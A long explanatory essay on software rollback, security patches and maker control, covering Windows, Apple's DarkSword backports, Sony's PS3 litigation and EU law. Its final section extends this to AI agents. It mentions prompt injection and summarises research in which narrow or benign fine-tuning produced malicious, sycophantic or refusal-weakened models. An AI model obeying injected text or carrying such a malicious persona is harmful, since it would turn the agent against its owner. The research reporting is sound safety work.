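Microsoft reached 145 million PCs with the setting in 20 hours. It sent the setting to PCs with version 1903 whether or not they had installed the update, and only 170,000 had done so when Microsoft made its decision. Vernon uses "rolled back" loosely to describe all 236 million PCs, since on most of them the change was already off when the update arrived and the faulty code never ran.

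This is Microsoft's own account of a case that went well. The problem got attention because games failed to start, which produced a recognisable pattern of complaints within days. An owner who merely preferred the way something worked before would be unlikely to prompt an investigation.

### Who may turn a change off

On a home PC, Microsoft decides whether to reverse a change. The PC downloads the setting that reverses the change from Windows Update within 24 hours, and the owner doesn't have to do anything. A PC that never connects to Windows Update gets neither the updates nor the reversals.

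In a company, the administrator decides whether to reverse a change, but only if Microsoft has made it reversible. For each fault, Microsoft publishes a Group Policy template, a small settings file that the administrator can apply to the company's PCs. If no template exists, the administrator can report the problem to Microsoft support and request one. Different versions of Windows often need different templates for the same fault.

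Vernon reported in 2021 that about 80% of the fixes in Windows 10 version 2004 and later had a switch, which suggests that makers can separate most small changes from the rest of an update if they plan for it. Microsoft could technically let home users choose the old behaviour for any of these fixes, but it uses the switches to repair its own mistakes, so owners can't necessarily reverse the fixes themselves.

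The reversals are also temporary. Vernon says they last "a few months at most", because Microsoft expects to correct the faulty fix and release it again. The old setting then stops working, so an owner who had come to prefer the old behaviour loses it again.

### Apple's removable patches

Apple applies the idea to security fixes, which Microsoft leaves out. It first did so with Rapid Security Responses, introduced with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura, and replaced them with Background Security Improvements starting with version 26.1 of its systems. Apple describes both in almost the same words. According to Maine (2026), *Reverse engineering Apple's silent security fixes*, the main difference is that the newer patches install silently.

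These patches can reach only part of the system. Apple has moved the Safari browser, its web engine WebKit and some shared system libraries into separate sealed disk images, which it calls cryptexes. Apple's security guide describes what happens to them:

1. The device downloads a patch together with an "antipatch" that reverses it.
2. It applies the patch to the disk images and asks Apple's server to sign the result for that device. The existing approval for the rest of the system doesn't change.
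3. After a restart, the kernel starts first and the device then loads the patched images.
4. If the owner removes the patch, the device uses the antipatch to return the images to their state at the last full update. She has to restart the device again to finish.

The owner can't choose which patches to remove. If she has three, she can only remove all three together, though she can reinstall them later. Apple can also remove the newest patch from people's devices through automatic updates.

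Apple also has a procedure for spotting bad patches. If certain apps seem to crash more often after a patch, Apple publishes their names on a service that devices check regularly. Each device then checks its own crash records. If one of those apps has crashed significantly more since the patch, the device notifies the owner and offers to remove the patch. The device reports this to Apple only if the owner has agreed to share such data.

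Apple released its first public Background Security Improvement on 17 March 2026. SecurityWeek's *Apple Debuts Background Security Improvements With Fresh WebKit Patches* lists versions for iPhones, iPads and Macs, each with "(a)" after the number, as in iOS 26.3.1 (a). The patch fixed a flaw in how WebKit separates web pages from different sources. A page served from one port of a computer could intercept a visitor's navigation to a page on another port, which might belong to someone else.

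Maine unpacked the iPhone version. The download was 26.5 MiB, compared with 3 to 17 GB for a full update. Most of it was a 15 MB patch for the system libraries and a reverse patch of the same size, so making the fix removable roughly doubled the download. Apple's *Background Security Improvements by date* still listed only this release in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the system would handle frequent patches or how many owners remove them.

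### Why Apple lets owners remove a security fix

According to the guide, owners can remove patches in case one causes a serious fault. The guide doesn't explain why Apple accepts the security risk of removing them, but the design keeps that risk fairly small.

Removing a patch returns the device only to the last full update. Apple already allows other devices to run that software, since an owner can turn off automatic installation of the patches and wait for the next full update. That update includes the fixes for everyone, which ends the exposure. After the March patch, the wait was about two weeks at most, because iOS 26.4 was available by 1 April.

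Apple can probably also release patches sooner because it can withdraw them. Maine recalls that a Rapid Security Response broke websites that couldn't handle the parentheses it added to the browser's user agent string. An owner who couldn't remove such a patch might turn off all future ones. Vaniea and colleagues found this kind of reaction to bad updates when they interviewed Windows users.

The strongest argument against removing a security patch is that attackers can use the patch to find the hole it fixes. Maine compared the patched and unpatched disk images and worked out what Apple had changed in the code. He also found two security changes that Apple's advisory didn't mention. One added a check for oversized numbers in the code that draws 3D graphics on web pages, and the other changed how the browser keeps track of background scripts. An attacker can make the same comparison on the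 day of release, so an owner who removes the patch is running software with a hole that others can find quite easily.

An owner who dislikes a new design can't get rid of it by removing Apple's patches, because they contain only urgent fixes. The design comes in the full update, which she can't remove. To keep the old design, she has to stay on the older version and hope that Apple backports the fixes to it. Apple did this with the WebKit flaw from the March patch, fixing it a week later in iOS 18.7.7, though at first only for a few older models (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7*, 2026).

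### DarkSword and the owners who stayed on iOS 18

DarkSword is a hacking tool that takes over an iPhone when its owner visits an infected website. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how it combines six vulnerabilities to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had used it since at least November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. In the Ukrainian case, the attackers placed it on legitimate websites they had broken into. The program it installed copied messages, location history, saved passwords and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets.

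Google reported the vulnerabilities to Apple in late 2025. The Western Australian government's cybersecurity centre, in WASOC's *Apple Active Exploit Chain DarkSword* (2026), lists the versions that fixed them:

| Vulnerabilities in the chain | Fixed in iOS 18 by | Fixed in iOS 26 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | Fixed before iOS 26 came out |
| 2 | 18.7.2 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 18.7.3 | 26.2 |
| 1 | No version listed as of 19 March 2026 | 26.3 |

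Many owners of newer iPhones stayed on iOS 18 because they disliked iOS 26's Liquid Glass design. They could install iOS 18.7.2 but not 18.7.3, which Apple released on 12 December 2025. The only iPhones listed in Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.3 and iPadOS 18.7.3* (2025) are the XS, XS Max and XR, which can't run iOS 26. The Apple news site Six Colors (2025) reported that newer iPhones on iOS 18 were offered only iOS 26.2, and heise online's *iOS 26 Mandatory for Newer iPhones* described the same restriction.

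Some accounts differ, but Apple's list of models and the reports from owners are better evidence. OSXDaily's *iOS 18.7.3 & iPadOS 18.7.3 Security Updates Released* (2025) presented the update as an alternative for anyone who didn't want iOS 26, and 9to5Mac's *Apple releases rare iOS 18 update for all iPhone users, update now* later called it the last iOS 18 release for all iPhones.

Newer iPhones could run the fixed version. 9to5Mac reported a workaround from Six Colors, whose readers were offered iOS 18.7.3 after they joined Apple's public test programme and chose the iOS 18 track. iPads that could run the new system also seemed to get the update in the usual way, and Apple released fixes for the two previous generations of macOS at about the same time as iOS 18.7.3. Apple had already written the fixes, so its refusal to supply them to newer iPhones was a choice.

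The number of people affected is uncertain. iDrop News' *Holding Out on iOS 26?* estimated that about 25% of iPhone users were still on iOS 18 in February 2026. 9to5Mac quoted Apple's figure that 74% of iPhones released in the previous four years had iOS 26. That figure excludes older models, and the other 26% may include phones on versions older than iOS 18. TechRepublic's *Apple Issues Rare Patch* (2026) put the number of vulnerable iPhones at up to 270 million.

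### Apple's reversal of 1 April 2026

Google published its findings on 18 March. Five days later, according to AppleInsider, someone posted the tool on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where less skilled attackers could get it too. Apple released iOS 18.7.7 on 24 March, but Malwarebytes' *Apple expands “DarkSword” patches to iOS 18.7.7* (2026) notes that it was again only for the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR and one old iPad.

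On 31 March Apple told *Wired* that it would make the update available to more devices the next day. MacRumors' *Apple to Issue Rare iOS 18 Software Update for DarkSword Exploit* (2026) called this surprising, because Apple doesn't normally backport fixes to phones that could run a newer system with the same protection. From 1 April every iPhone still on iOS 18 could install 18.7.7.

Phones with automatic updates turned on installed the update. According to Apple's *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks*, phones with older versions of iOS 18 would also show an alert about a "Critical Security Update". Other owners had to look for it. TidBITS's *Apple Offers iOS 18.7.7 Security Update as Alternative to iOS 26.4 Upgrade* (2026) told readers to scroll past the offer of iOS 26.4 to a section headed "Also Available".

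Several commenters on the MacRumors article were angry that Apple had held back an existing update, and the record largely supports them. According to Apple's notes, the fixes for DarkSword first shipped in 2025, and none of the six vulnerabilities is listed as new in 18.7.7. Owners of newer phones mainly needed the fixes from 18.7.3, which Apple had finished in December. 9to5Mac reported that the April release was a new build, so Apple had some work to do, but it didn't have to develop the fixes.

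Apple's statement about 2025 fits only five of the six vulnerabilities. Apple fixed the sixth in iOS 26.3, which came out in 2026, and the notes for 18.7.7 don't mention it, so it is unclear whether 18.7.7 includes that fix. Apple's claim that phones with 18.7.7 are protected from these attacks can be true even without it, because an attack that needs several vulnerabilities fails if one of them is fixed.

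Vincenzo Iozzo, a security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Apple Expands iOS 18 Security Updates Amid DarkSword Threat*, thought Apple had changed its mind because the DarkSword tool was reliable and easy to obtain. MacRumors' *Apple Issues Rare iOS 18 Security Update to Protect Against DarkSword Exploit* (2026) noted that Apple normally uses security fixes to push people towards the newest version. Help Net Security's *DarkSword exploit forces Apple to loosen its patching policy* described the release as a shift in the company's approach.

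It is too early to call the shift permanent. Apple offered iOS 26.7 that September, but it had offered iOS 18.7 in the same way a year earlier, then stopped providing iOS 18 updates to newer phones three months later.

### Owners who had already moved

The April update helped people who had stayed on iOS 18, but not those who had already reluctantly installed iOS 26, some of them because of DarkSword. One person wrote on MacRumors that they had updated less than six hours before the news, purely because of the attacks. A TidBITS reader who had moved several family devices to iOS 26 the week before remarked that Apple was teaching people to delay updating.

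Another TidBITS reader had upgraded a relative's iPad Air, and the relative now disliked it. The reader asked whether they could erase it, install 18.7.7 and restore a backup from before the upgrade. A second reader replied that this would need a full installer, which Apple hadn't provided for that model. Others found that 18.7.7 appeared on the device itself but not when they connected it to a computer. As with iOS 18.7, iPhone owners who had left iOS 18 had no restore file that would let them go back.

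A few comments from irritated readers can't show how common this complaint was, but they describe a real incentive to delay security updates. Owners who promptly followed Apple's security advice in late March were stuck with a design they disliked, while those who waited another week got the fixes and kept the old design. Waiting left them exposed for that week to an attack tool that anyone could download.

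### What each method costs the maker

With Known Issue Rollback, Microsoft has to keep two versions of the code that each fix changes. If an update has n fixes that Microsoft can switch off independently, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Ten fixes give 1,024, far too many to test one by one. In practice, Microsoft turns off only the occasional faulty fix and leaves nearly all the others on. The number of combinations would matter much more if every owner could choose their own. Each reversal is also short-lived, so Microsoft doesn't have to support an unusual combination for years.

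Apple avoids most of these combinations by stacking its patches. The owner can remove only the whole stack, and Apple can remove the newest patch. Ten patches therefore give 11 states, from none installed to all ten. But an owner who has trouble with one patch has to give up the other nine as well, unless the faulty patch is the newest and Apple withdraws it.

A maker that backports security fixes has to adapt each fix to each older version and test it on every model that can run that version. In March 2026 Apple was supplying security fixes for iOS 15, 16, 18 and 26. Supporting newer phones on iOS 18 probably took only modest extra work, since Apple was already producing the fixes for the iPhone XS and XR, but it still had to test them on many more models.

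| | Known Issue Rollback | Background Security Improvements | Backport |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner goes without | One ordinary bug fix | All the small patches since the last full update | The newest version's features |
| Who decides | Microsoft, or an administrator with Microsoft's template | The owner or Apple | The maker offers it and the owner chooses |
| What the maker has to duplicate | The old code, kept beside the new | A reverse patch for each patch | Each fix, for each older version |
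| How long it lasts | A few months at most | Until the next full update | Until the maker stops supporting the older version |

### Changes that cannot be separated

All three methods work only if the maker can separate the change someone wants to undo from the fixes they want to keep. Microsoft separates them inside the program, Apple puts certain components in their own disk images, and a backport relies on a fix working without the rest of the new version.

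Even a small patch can contain more than the fix. Maine found that Apple's first Background Security Improvement also removed the model numbers of unannounced Macs and iPads from two system libraries. He thought Apple had probably included these libraries because it had to rebuild them along with WebKit. Removing the patch also restored the older libraries. This did no harm, but in a larger update the same kind of dependency could prevent owners from removing a feature they dislike without also losing a security fix.

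Sometimes the security fix is itself the change a user wants to reverse. Before the March patch, a web page on one port could intercept a visitor's move to another port. The patch closed this hole. If a company had built an internal website that relied on the old behaviour, no switch or backport could restore that behaviour without reopening the hole.

A new version may also have defences that depend on its redesign. Apple recommends iOS 26 even to people who can install 18.7.7, because it "contains the strongest security protections". A maker can backport the fix for a known hole quite easily, but a general defence against undiscovered holes may require changes throughout the system. An owner who stays on a patched older version can therefore be safe from DarkSword and still be easier to attack than someone on iOS 26.

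At least most of the security fixes did not depend on Liquid Glass, the redesign that many owners wanted to avoid. Apple showed this by shipping the fixes on iOS 18, which lacks the redesign, to phones that could also run the newer system.

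## Who decides which versions are too old

The maker alone decides when to raise the minimum accepted version. The device can't check whether the release that raises it fixes a security flaw, or what else that release changes.

### What else a security label can carry

A maker could stop owners from going back by mislabeling an ordinary release as a security release, or by bundling an unwelcome change with a real security fix. Suppose version 1.3 of the door lock's firmware lets the owner unlock the door from her phone without an internet connection. Version 1.4 fixes a real flaw in the radio code, so the maker accurately labels it a security release and raises the security counter from 2 to 3. The same release moves phone unlocking to a paid online service. Once the lock has run 1.4, it refuses 1.3, and the owner can get the free feature back only if the maker publishes a version of 1.3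 with the fix and a counter of 3.

Outsiders can see that an anti-rollback number has risen, as DroidWin did by reading OnePlus's firmware files. Determining whether the increase was necessary is much harder. A researcher can compare two versions and look for a security fix, but not finding one doesn't prove there was no flaw.

When a maker cites "security", it may also be unclear whose security it means. OnePlus gave only "device security" as its reason for pausing downgrades, and Android Authority's columnist suspected that the company really wanted to stop grey-market resellers. They had been buying cheaper Chinese phones, installing the global software and selling them in the West, which a lock on older and foreign versions would prevent. The columnist offered no inside evidence for this. OnePlus's stated reason also has some support, since Hay had shown in 2017 that switching between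 the two editions of its software could remove three months of fixes. The same lock can protect owners from attackers and the company from resellers, and OnePlus's one-line statement doesn't show which purpose mattered more.

### Sony removes Linux from the PlayStation 3

Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006 with a feature called Other OS, which let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011), Sony released a new model without the feature in 2009 but assured owners of the older model that they would keep it. The next year, Sony released firmware update 3.21, which disabled the feature on their consoles too.

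Sony cited security concerns, according to Fortune (2016). Early in 2010, a 20-year-old hacker, George Hotz, had broken the console's protections. Courthouse News reported that his method gave users control of the main and graphics processors and let them play pirated games. The owners who later sued alleged that Sony actually wanted to save money.

Hotz had started his attack from Linux running under Other OS, so the feature did provide a way to attack the console. But the attack mainly threatened Sony's control over which games the console would play. Owners who ran Linux on their own consoles lost the feature, even though the vulnerability posed little risk to them.

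Owners who declined the update lost access to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, and couldn't use future games or Blu-ray films that needed the newer firmware. Installing the update removed Linux, and Sony offered no way back to the earlier firmware.

### Eight years of litigation

Owners sued Sony in 2010. Their lawyers compared it to a car maker that disables the battery in hybrids it has already sold, forcing the owners to run on petrol. Judge Richard Seeborg instead compared it to a car maker that also runs a driving park and admits only hybrids with the battery disabled. Owners who stay away still have a complete car. Likewise, he reasoned, a console without the update still played its existing games and ran Linux, and Sony had no duty to keep its network open to anyone. He wrote that the decision to update may have been hard, "but it was still a choice", and dismissed the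 case in December 2011.

Seeborg rejected a claim under the US law against computer hacking because owners had installed the update themselves and had not alleged that Sony hid its effect. A maker that raises a minimum version without telling anyone would find that defence harder to use.

In January 2014 the Ninth Circuit appeal court revived five of the 15 claims, by Top Class Actions' count. The law blog post *Ninth Circuit revives consumer claims against Sony* (2014) explains which. The warranty claims stayed dismissed, partly because Sony's terms had warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality". The claims about misleading advertising and unfair business practice could go ahead. Owners said they had paid more for a console that did both things, and couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss because refusing the update would have cut them off from the network. The court thought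 this was enough for the claims to proceed, but didn't decide whether it was true.

Sony then settled. According to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, the terms proposed in June 2016 offered $55 to owners who could prove they had installed Linux, and $9 to those who could show only that they had bought the console for the feature or that the update had harmed them. The class included about 10 million buyers, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Sony settling PS3 Other OS suit*. In February 2017, a new judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, withheld final approval because many owners would not have the proof required to claim (Tassin, 2017). A revised settlement followed, and Top Class Actions now lists it as closed.

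No court decided whether Sony's security reason was sound or justified the loss. The claims that survived depended on what Sony had advertised. A maker that promises less when it sells a device therefore faces less legal risk if it later removes a feature.

### The case for one current version

David Brown gives the best argument for the makers' side, which is that developers often can't tell which of their fixes matter for security. He says every release should raise the counter, a rule Apple nearly follows on iPhones. The rule would also remove the need to decide which releases deserve a higher number.

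Attackers do use old firmware. *TID-216*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, cites the hacking group BlackTech. The group installs older firmware on a victim's equipment, uses its vulnerabilities to alter it in memory, and then moves from a company's small foreign subsidiaries to its headquarters.

Allowing only one current version makes every change permanent, including those unrelated to security. Makers can support more than one safe version when they want to, as Apple did in April 2026 when it offered iOS 18.7.7 to phones that could run iOS 26. Brown's workaround, which MITRE also mentions, is to republish old code under a higher version number, but the maker still decides whether an old version comes back.

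### The Free Software Foundation and GPLv3

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to change the software they run, tried to use copyright to give owners that decision. In 2007 it published version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), a licence that programmers can attach to their code. One target was TiVo, whose video recorders ran Linux but blocked any copy the owner had modified.

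Under GPLv3, a company that sells a consumer device containing covered software must supply the source code together with "Installation Information". This means whatever methods, keys or other information an owner needs to install a modified version on that device and run it. The device may not stop working merely because she modified the software. There are limits:

- The duty doesn't apply if nobody, including the maker, can install modified software on the device, for example because the software is in read-only memory.
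- The maker doesn't have to provide support, warranty or updates for a modified device.
- The maker may deny a modified device access to a network, but only if the modification itself seriously harms the network's operation or breaks its communication rules.

An owner with these rights doesn't need the maker to backport security fixes. She, or a volunteer project she trusts, can add a fix to the old version and install the result. The terms also seem compatible with a minimum accepted version, as long as the owner can sign her own build with a high enough version number. If Sony's firmware had been under this licence, the network clause would have restricted the company's main means of pressure.

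An installation key is also useful to attackers, although a maker can meet this objection by giving each device its own key or by letting the owner install hers. In practice, the licence is also limited because it binds only makers who use code released under it. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, thought that a hardware maker should be free to restrict its own devices, and he kept the kernel under GPLv2. Android phones use that kernel and Apple wrote its own, so GPLv3 has little effect on most phones.

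### Consumer and repair groups

In September 2024 Consumer Reports, the campaign group U.S. PIRG, the repair company iFixit and others asked the US Federal Trade Commission for guidance on "software tethering", their name for makers' use of software to control a product after someone has bought it. Techdirt similarly complained in *Sony Settlement Gives PS3 Owners $9 After Company Made Console Less Useful* that buyers can't be sure a device will keep working as advertised.

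Their strongest point is that a maker who removes a feature a few years after the sale takes away something the buyer paid for, whatever the reason. Owners in the Sony case argued this, and it was the part of their case that survived the appeal.

But a maker can't promise that every feature will stay safe for the life of the product. Other OS turned out to be a way into the console, and keeping it would have left that security hole open. If a feature can't be separated from the hole it creates, a refund may be fairer than a right to roll back. In the Sony settlement, though, owners waited more than six years for an offer of $9 or $55, and many had no receipt.

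### GrapheneOS

The GrapheneOS project, which develops a hardened version of Android for Pixel phones, wants both owner control and downgrade protection. It chose Pixels partly because owners can lock them again with a key other than Google's. It asks that any future phone it supports allow this too, and that the phone have rollback protection for both the firmware and the operating system. GrapheneOS's own updater won't install older releases.

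The project's position is harder to dismiss than a phone company's because the project has no hardware sales to protect and no grey market to worry about. Some of its users expect to face skilled attackers, and an old release that still installs puts them in danger. An owner who dislikes the project's direction can unlock the phone and install something else.

She has to erase the phone to do that, however. As long as she stays with the project, she is in much the same position as any other phone owner, because the project decides which of its releases are too old. She can replace the project more easily than Google or Apple, but only on the few models that accept other keys.

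### What NIST recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidelines that federal agencies follow and companies may adopt. Its *BIOS Protection Guidelines*, SP 800-147 (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011), covers the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. In an accompanying bulletin, NIST (2011) calls a return to a vulnerable BIOS "a particularly insidious attack".

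Even so, *BIOS Protection Guidelines* includes an authorised rollback to an earlier version among the ways to recover a PC. Protection against other rollbacks was a "SHOULD". Andrew Regenscheid, who co-wrote the guidelines, explained in an interview in Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193* that this meant NIST recommended the protection, but a maker could leave it out and still claim to comply.

The successor, SP 800-193, covers all the firmware in a computer and is stricter. In the May 2017 draft, Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the update mechanism "shall" be capable of preventing unauthorised updates to an earlier version with a security weakness. NIST published the final version a year later. The important word is "unauthorised". The draft distinguishes two questions about an update:

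- Is it authentic? The device answers this by checking the manufacturer's signature.
- Is it authorised? Permission to install it typically comes from the device's owner.

On this view, the manufacturer vouches for the old version and the owner decides whether to install it. Regenscheid notes that a rollback can rescue a computer from a faulty update, and suggests that the process might require someone to be physically present. He even describes an administrator at the machine installing earlier firmware on a device that doesn't otherwise allow rollback, but warns that such a device is vulnerable to a dishonest administrator.

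The 2011 guidelines included an optional scheme called countersigning, which made the owner's permission part of the signature check. The manufacturer signs an update, the organisation that owns the PCs signs it too, and the PCs install only updates with both signatures. The organisation could then refuse an update that raised the minimum version, but countersigning wouldn't let it bring back an old version after the minimum had risen. Regenscheid knew of no major PC maker whose products supported countersigning.

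### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, an October 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, comes closer to addressing the owner's complaint. One of its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, states that users should not have to install new functions just to get the latest security fixes. Several of the Act's provisions affect rollback.

| Provision | Rule | What it means for an owner who dislikes an update |
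|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part I, point 2(c) | Automatic security updates need an easy opt-out and an option to postpone | She can wait |
| Annex I, Part II, point 2 | Security updates must come separately from functionality updates "where technically feasible" | She may get the fix without the new design |
| Article 13(8) | The maker must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter | Fixes keep coming |
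| Article 13(9) | Each security update must stay available for at least ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer | She may be able to reinstall it later |
| Article 13(10) | The maker may fix only its latest substantially modified version if users can move to it without cost | She may have to accept the new version after all |
| Article 13(11) | The maker may keep a public archive of old versions, with a clear warning about unsupported software | She has no right to an archive |

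Article 13(10) undoes much of the rule on separate updates by letting the maker stop fixing an older version if the newest one is free and runs on the customer's existing equipment. Apple applied almost the same rule in December 2025, when it released iOS 18.7.3 only for iPhones that couldn't run iOS 26. On a plain reading, the Act would allow this if iOS 26 counts as a substantially modified version. That depends on whether the changes affect the product's compliance with the security requirements or alter its intended purpose. Regulators have yet to apply this test to a yearly phone update.

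It is also unclear whether a security update counts as "available" under Article 13(9) once Apple's server stops authorising it. People can still download the file, but no phone will install it. The Act doesn't explicitly give owners a right to return to an earlier version or limit when a maker may raise the minimum version.

Under the regulation as adopted, most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. For a product on the market before the 2027 date, the other duties apply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Breaking the main requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

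### Possible checks on the maker

The simplest check would be for makers to publish a reason each time they raise the minimum version. Google voluntarily gave one for the Pixel 6. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to describe the vulnerabilities they have fixed, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. A rule that makers must also announce each increase and name the flaw that made it necessary is still only a proposal. Naming the flaw would help attackers to some extent, but they can already compare the old and new versions, as Maine did with Apple's patch, and a short delay would remove most of the remaining risk.

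Google has kept a limited public log of Pixel releases since 2023. Each entry identifies a system build and gives a hash of its vbmeta, the signed file that also contains the rollback index. The entries form a tree of hashes, so Google can add new ones but can't change old ones without detection. An owner can use the log to check that her phone runs a build that Google released publicly. The log doesn't include the reason an index rose, but a maker could add the old number, the new number and the reason to each entry. The maker couldn't then change its explanation without detection, and outsiders could count the times it raised the minimum but named no flaw.

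These decisions get almost no outside review. Regenscheid said that nobody formally certified PCs against the 2011 BIOS guidelines. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities will be able to demand a maker's technical documents, and operating systems and boot managers belong to a product class with special assessment procedures. But these reviews assess whether a product is secure enough, not whether the maker blocked more old versions than it needed to.

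Requiring approval before every increase in the minimum version would leave known security holes open during the review. Reviewing the increase afterwards would be safer where the maker can reverse it, as Apple can on its server. A blown fuse cannot be restored, so the case for advance review is strongest when fuses enforce the increase.

The decision can also be delayed without being left entirely to the maker. In a method MITRE calls "update on command", a device installs the new version but raises its minimum allowed version only when an authorised management service sends a secure message. Until then, the device can return to the old version. MITRE describes the service as waiting until the new version has shown no faults. A company could run the service for its own devices and consider unwanted changes as well as faults, but the devices would remain open to downgrade attacks until the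 minimum was raised.

A duty to offer a backport would help owners most but also put the greatest burden on makers. The Cyber Resilience Act will impose something like it from December 2027 for people whose devices can't run the newest version. For everyone else it remains a proposal. A narrower duty would apply only when a maker raises the minimum accepted version and removes a feature in the same release. The maker would then have to publish the previous version with the fix and the new counter value, so that devices that had already updated could install it. In the door lock example, this would be version 1.3, with the radio fix, counter 3 and free unlocking. If the feature itself was the vulnerability, as with Other OS, no such version could exist, and the maker would have to show this and compensate the owner.

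## Whether an AI agent's values can be separated from its security fixes

A lock maker can add a radio fix to older firmware because the fix and the phone-unlocking feature are separate pieces of code. A personal AI agent, a program that uses a language model to act for one person by doing things like answering email or paying bills, is harder to separate into parts. Most of its behaviour comes from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Nobody has a list of which weights set the agent's manner and which make it refuse a dangerous request.

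An agent's value settings determine its priorities, its manner and what it will or will not do for its owner. Its security fixes make it harder for other people to turn it against its owner or use it to cause harm. For example, an agent may follow text hidden in an email or web page as if its owner had written it. An owner who dislikes a new version's values wants the old value settings with the new security fixes, much as some iPhone owners wanted the old design with the new patches.

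### The parts of an agent

| Part | What it is | Value settings? | Security fixes? | Can the maker replace it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers set by training | Yes | Yes | Only as a whole |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights trained on top of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it fits only the model it was made for |
| Written instructions | Text the model reads before each conversation | Yes | Some | Very easily |
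| Memory | Notes about the owner and earlier conversations | Indirectly | No | Yes, but the agent forgets what it knew about her |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers | Some | Yes | Easily |
| Tool permissions | The accounts, files and payments the agent may use | Some | Yes | Easily |

If the maker changed the agent's manner by rewriting its instructions, it can restore the old text without changing anything else. Changes to the weights are harder to separate, because a new model version usually alters both manner and defences. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT's models. Developers test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into a single updated model. They cannot then switch off one adjustment, as Microsoft can switch off a single change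 with Known Issue Rollback.

Memory can also interfere with a rollback. OpenAI found cases in which a user's stored memories made a model's flattery worse, though it had no evidence that they did so generally. An owner who restores an earlier model but keeps newer memories may therefore not get the earlier behaviour back.

The maker could restore the old manner in the new weights or add the new defences to the old weights. Either way, it has to change one kind of behaviour without affecting the other.

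### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often change a finished model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked them 44 test questions. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally, but those trained on wrong answers in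 any of the subjects sometimes promoted crime or harm. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies improved their behaviour.

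One explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. A bad character is more likely to give bad car advice, so training on that advice strengthens the character and makes the model more likely to say other things the character would say. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with a test on one model. The relevant pattern of activity existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training prevented the broad change in behavior, but none of the researchers' later edits to the weights removed that change.

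A model's character and defences also change together. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compared models' internal features before and after such training. Features for manipulation and sarcasm grew stronger, while those for refusing requests, responding to a crisis and acting as an assistant grew weaker. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to safety. The researchers sorted the features by hand, so the categories are partly a matter of judgement.

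An owner who wants a friendlier agent would not train it on insecure code, so these experiments show a worse case than hers. But *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which ordinary, harmless training data also weakened a model's refusals. One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and another is that its effects depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can easily overwrite.

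Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's safety alignment. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that accept audio, fine-tuning them on four harmless datasets. The success rate of harmful requests rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers had filtered the recordings before training, so randomly selected recordings might do less harm.

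### Training a model back

Some of this damage is easy to repair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its test answers were still misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned.

But the repaired models still differed from the original. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their earlier levels after 180 steps. The copy repaired with health advice had stopped suggesting crimes, but it was still more likely than the copy repaired with secure code to write insecure code, the habit that had caused the problem.

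Other models recovered less well. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about pictures. A grader scored the model's answer 95 for misalignment after narrow training and 55 after further training on harmless data.

Retraining a model to undo a change is therefore not a rollback. To restore exactly what the owner had, the maker must keep a copy of the old weights or put each change in a detachable adapter. Detaching an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, provided nobody has merged the adapter into them.

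### An old manner on a new model

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the experiment closest to an owner's wish in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the model's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the result, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o.

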